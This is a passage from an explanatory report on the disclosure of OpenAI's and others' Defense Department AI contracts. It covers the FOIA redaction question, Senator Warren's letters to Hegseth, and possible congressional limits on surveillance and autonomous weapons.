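Under the official acknowledgment test, The Intercept could argue that the government had already disclosed the hidden text on Mission Models if that text repeated the released text. But OpenAI and the Department both say the final wording is different. If they are right, the texts do not match and the redaction can stay. No corrected version of P00003 had become public by early December 2026.

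Still, the release prompted more precise statements than those in OpenAI's blog post. Anyone with the correct document could check whether a particular phrase appears in the signed contract.

The other released papers show that the companies have regular chances to explain their interpretations to the Department. All four 2025 agreements provide for the two sides to share information, including through briefings at technical meetings and feedback on the Department's AI strategies. OpenAI could use these exchanges to raise its reading of the surveillance limits.

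### Letters and bills in Congress

Members of Congress can use a company's statements to question the Department. In her letter of 6 July, Senator Warren cited OpenAI's blog post when she asked Hegseth whether the company's terms had changed since 28 February. She also asked about matters that OpenAI's explanations had left unclear: whether the Department plans to change Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, whether it uses AI to analyze bulk data on Americans, and whether the eight agreements allow incidental surveillance. She requested answers by 20 July, in unclassified form as far as possible.

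One senator cannot force the Department to reply. That would take a committee with enough votes to issue a subpoena. Warren had already written in March and did not learn what the contracts say.

A written answer from Hegseth would be more useful than anything OpenAI has posted, because he would be describing his own Department's conduct. If he wrote that the Department does not analyze purchased data on Americans in bulk, OpenAI could use the letter as evidence of how the Department understood the limit. If he wrote that it does analyze such data, OpenAI would know that the Department reads the contract differently, and could no longer rely on the Department's silence. Either answer would also be an official, documented disclosure under FOIA.

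At the end of April, Axios reported that Congress was far from passing any safeguards on military AI. Advocacy groups hoped to add some to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, which committees in both chambers planned to take up over the summer. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wanted more openness about the companies' dealings with the Pentagon. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, proposed a "five-second rule" to give a human operator at least a few seconds to consider an AI weapon's decision rather than approve it automatically. In July, Warren wrote that no law prohibits the Department from using lethal autonomous weapons.

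The companies' statements could help such a bill. OpenAI and Google have both said publicly that AI should not be used for mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human control, so they would find it awkward to lobby against a law that required only this. The Department's own statements also make such a law somewhat harder for it to oppose. During the March dispute, its officials argued that they follow the law and that a private company should not dictate to them, an objection that does not apply to limits set by Congress.

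To turn a red line into a statute, Congress would have to define terms that the companies have left vague, such as "mass surveillance" and "human oversight". It would not have to reopen any of the contracts, because they allow only lawful uses. A new ban would therefore narrow what the Department may do under all of them, including Google's, on the day it took effect.
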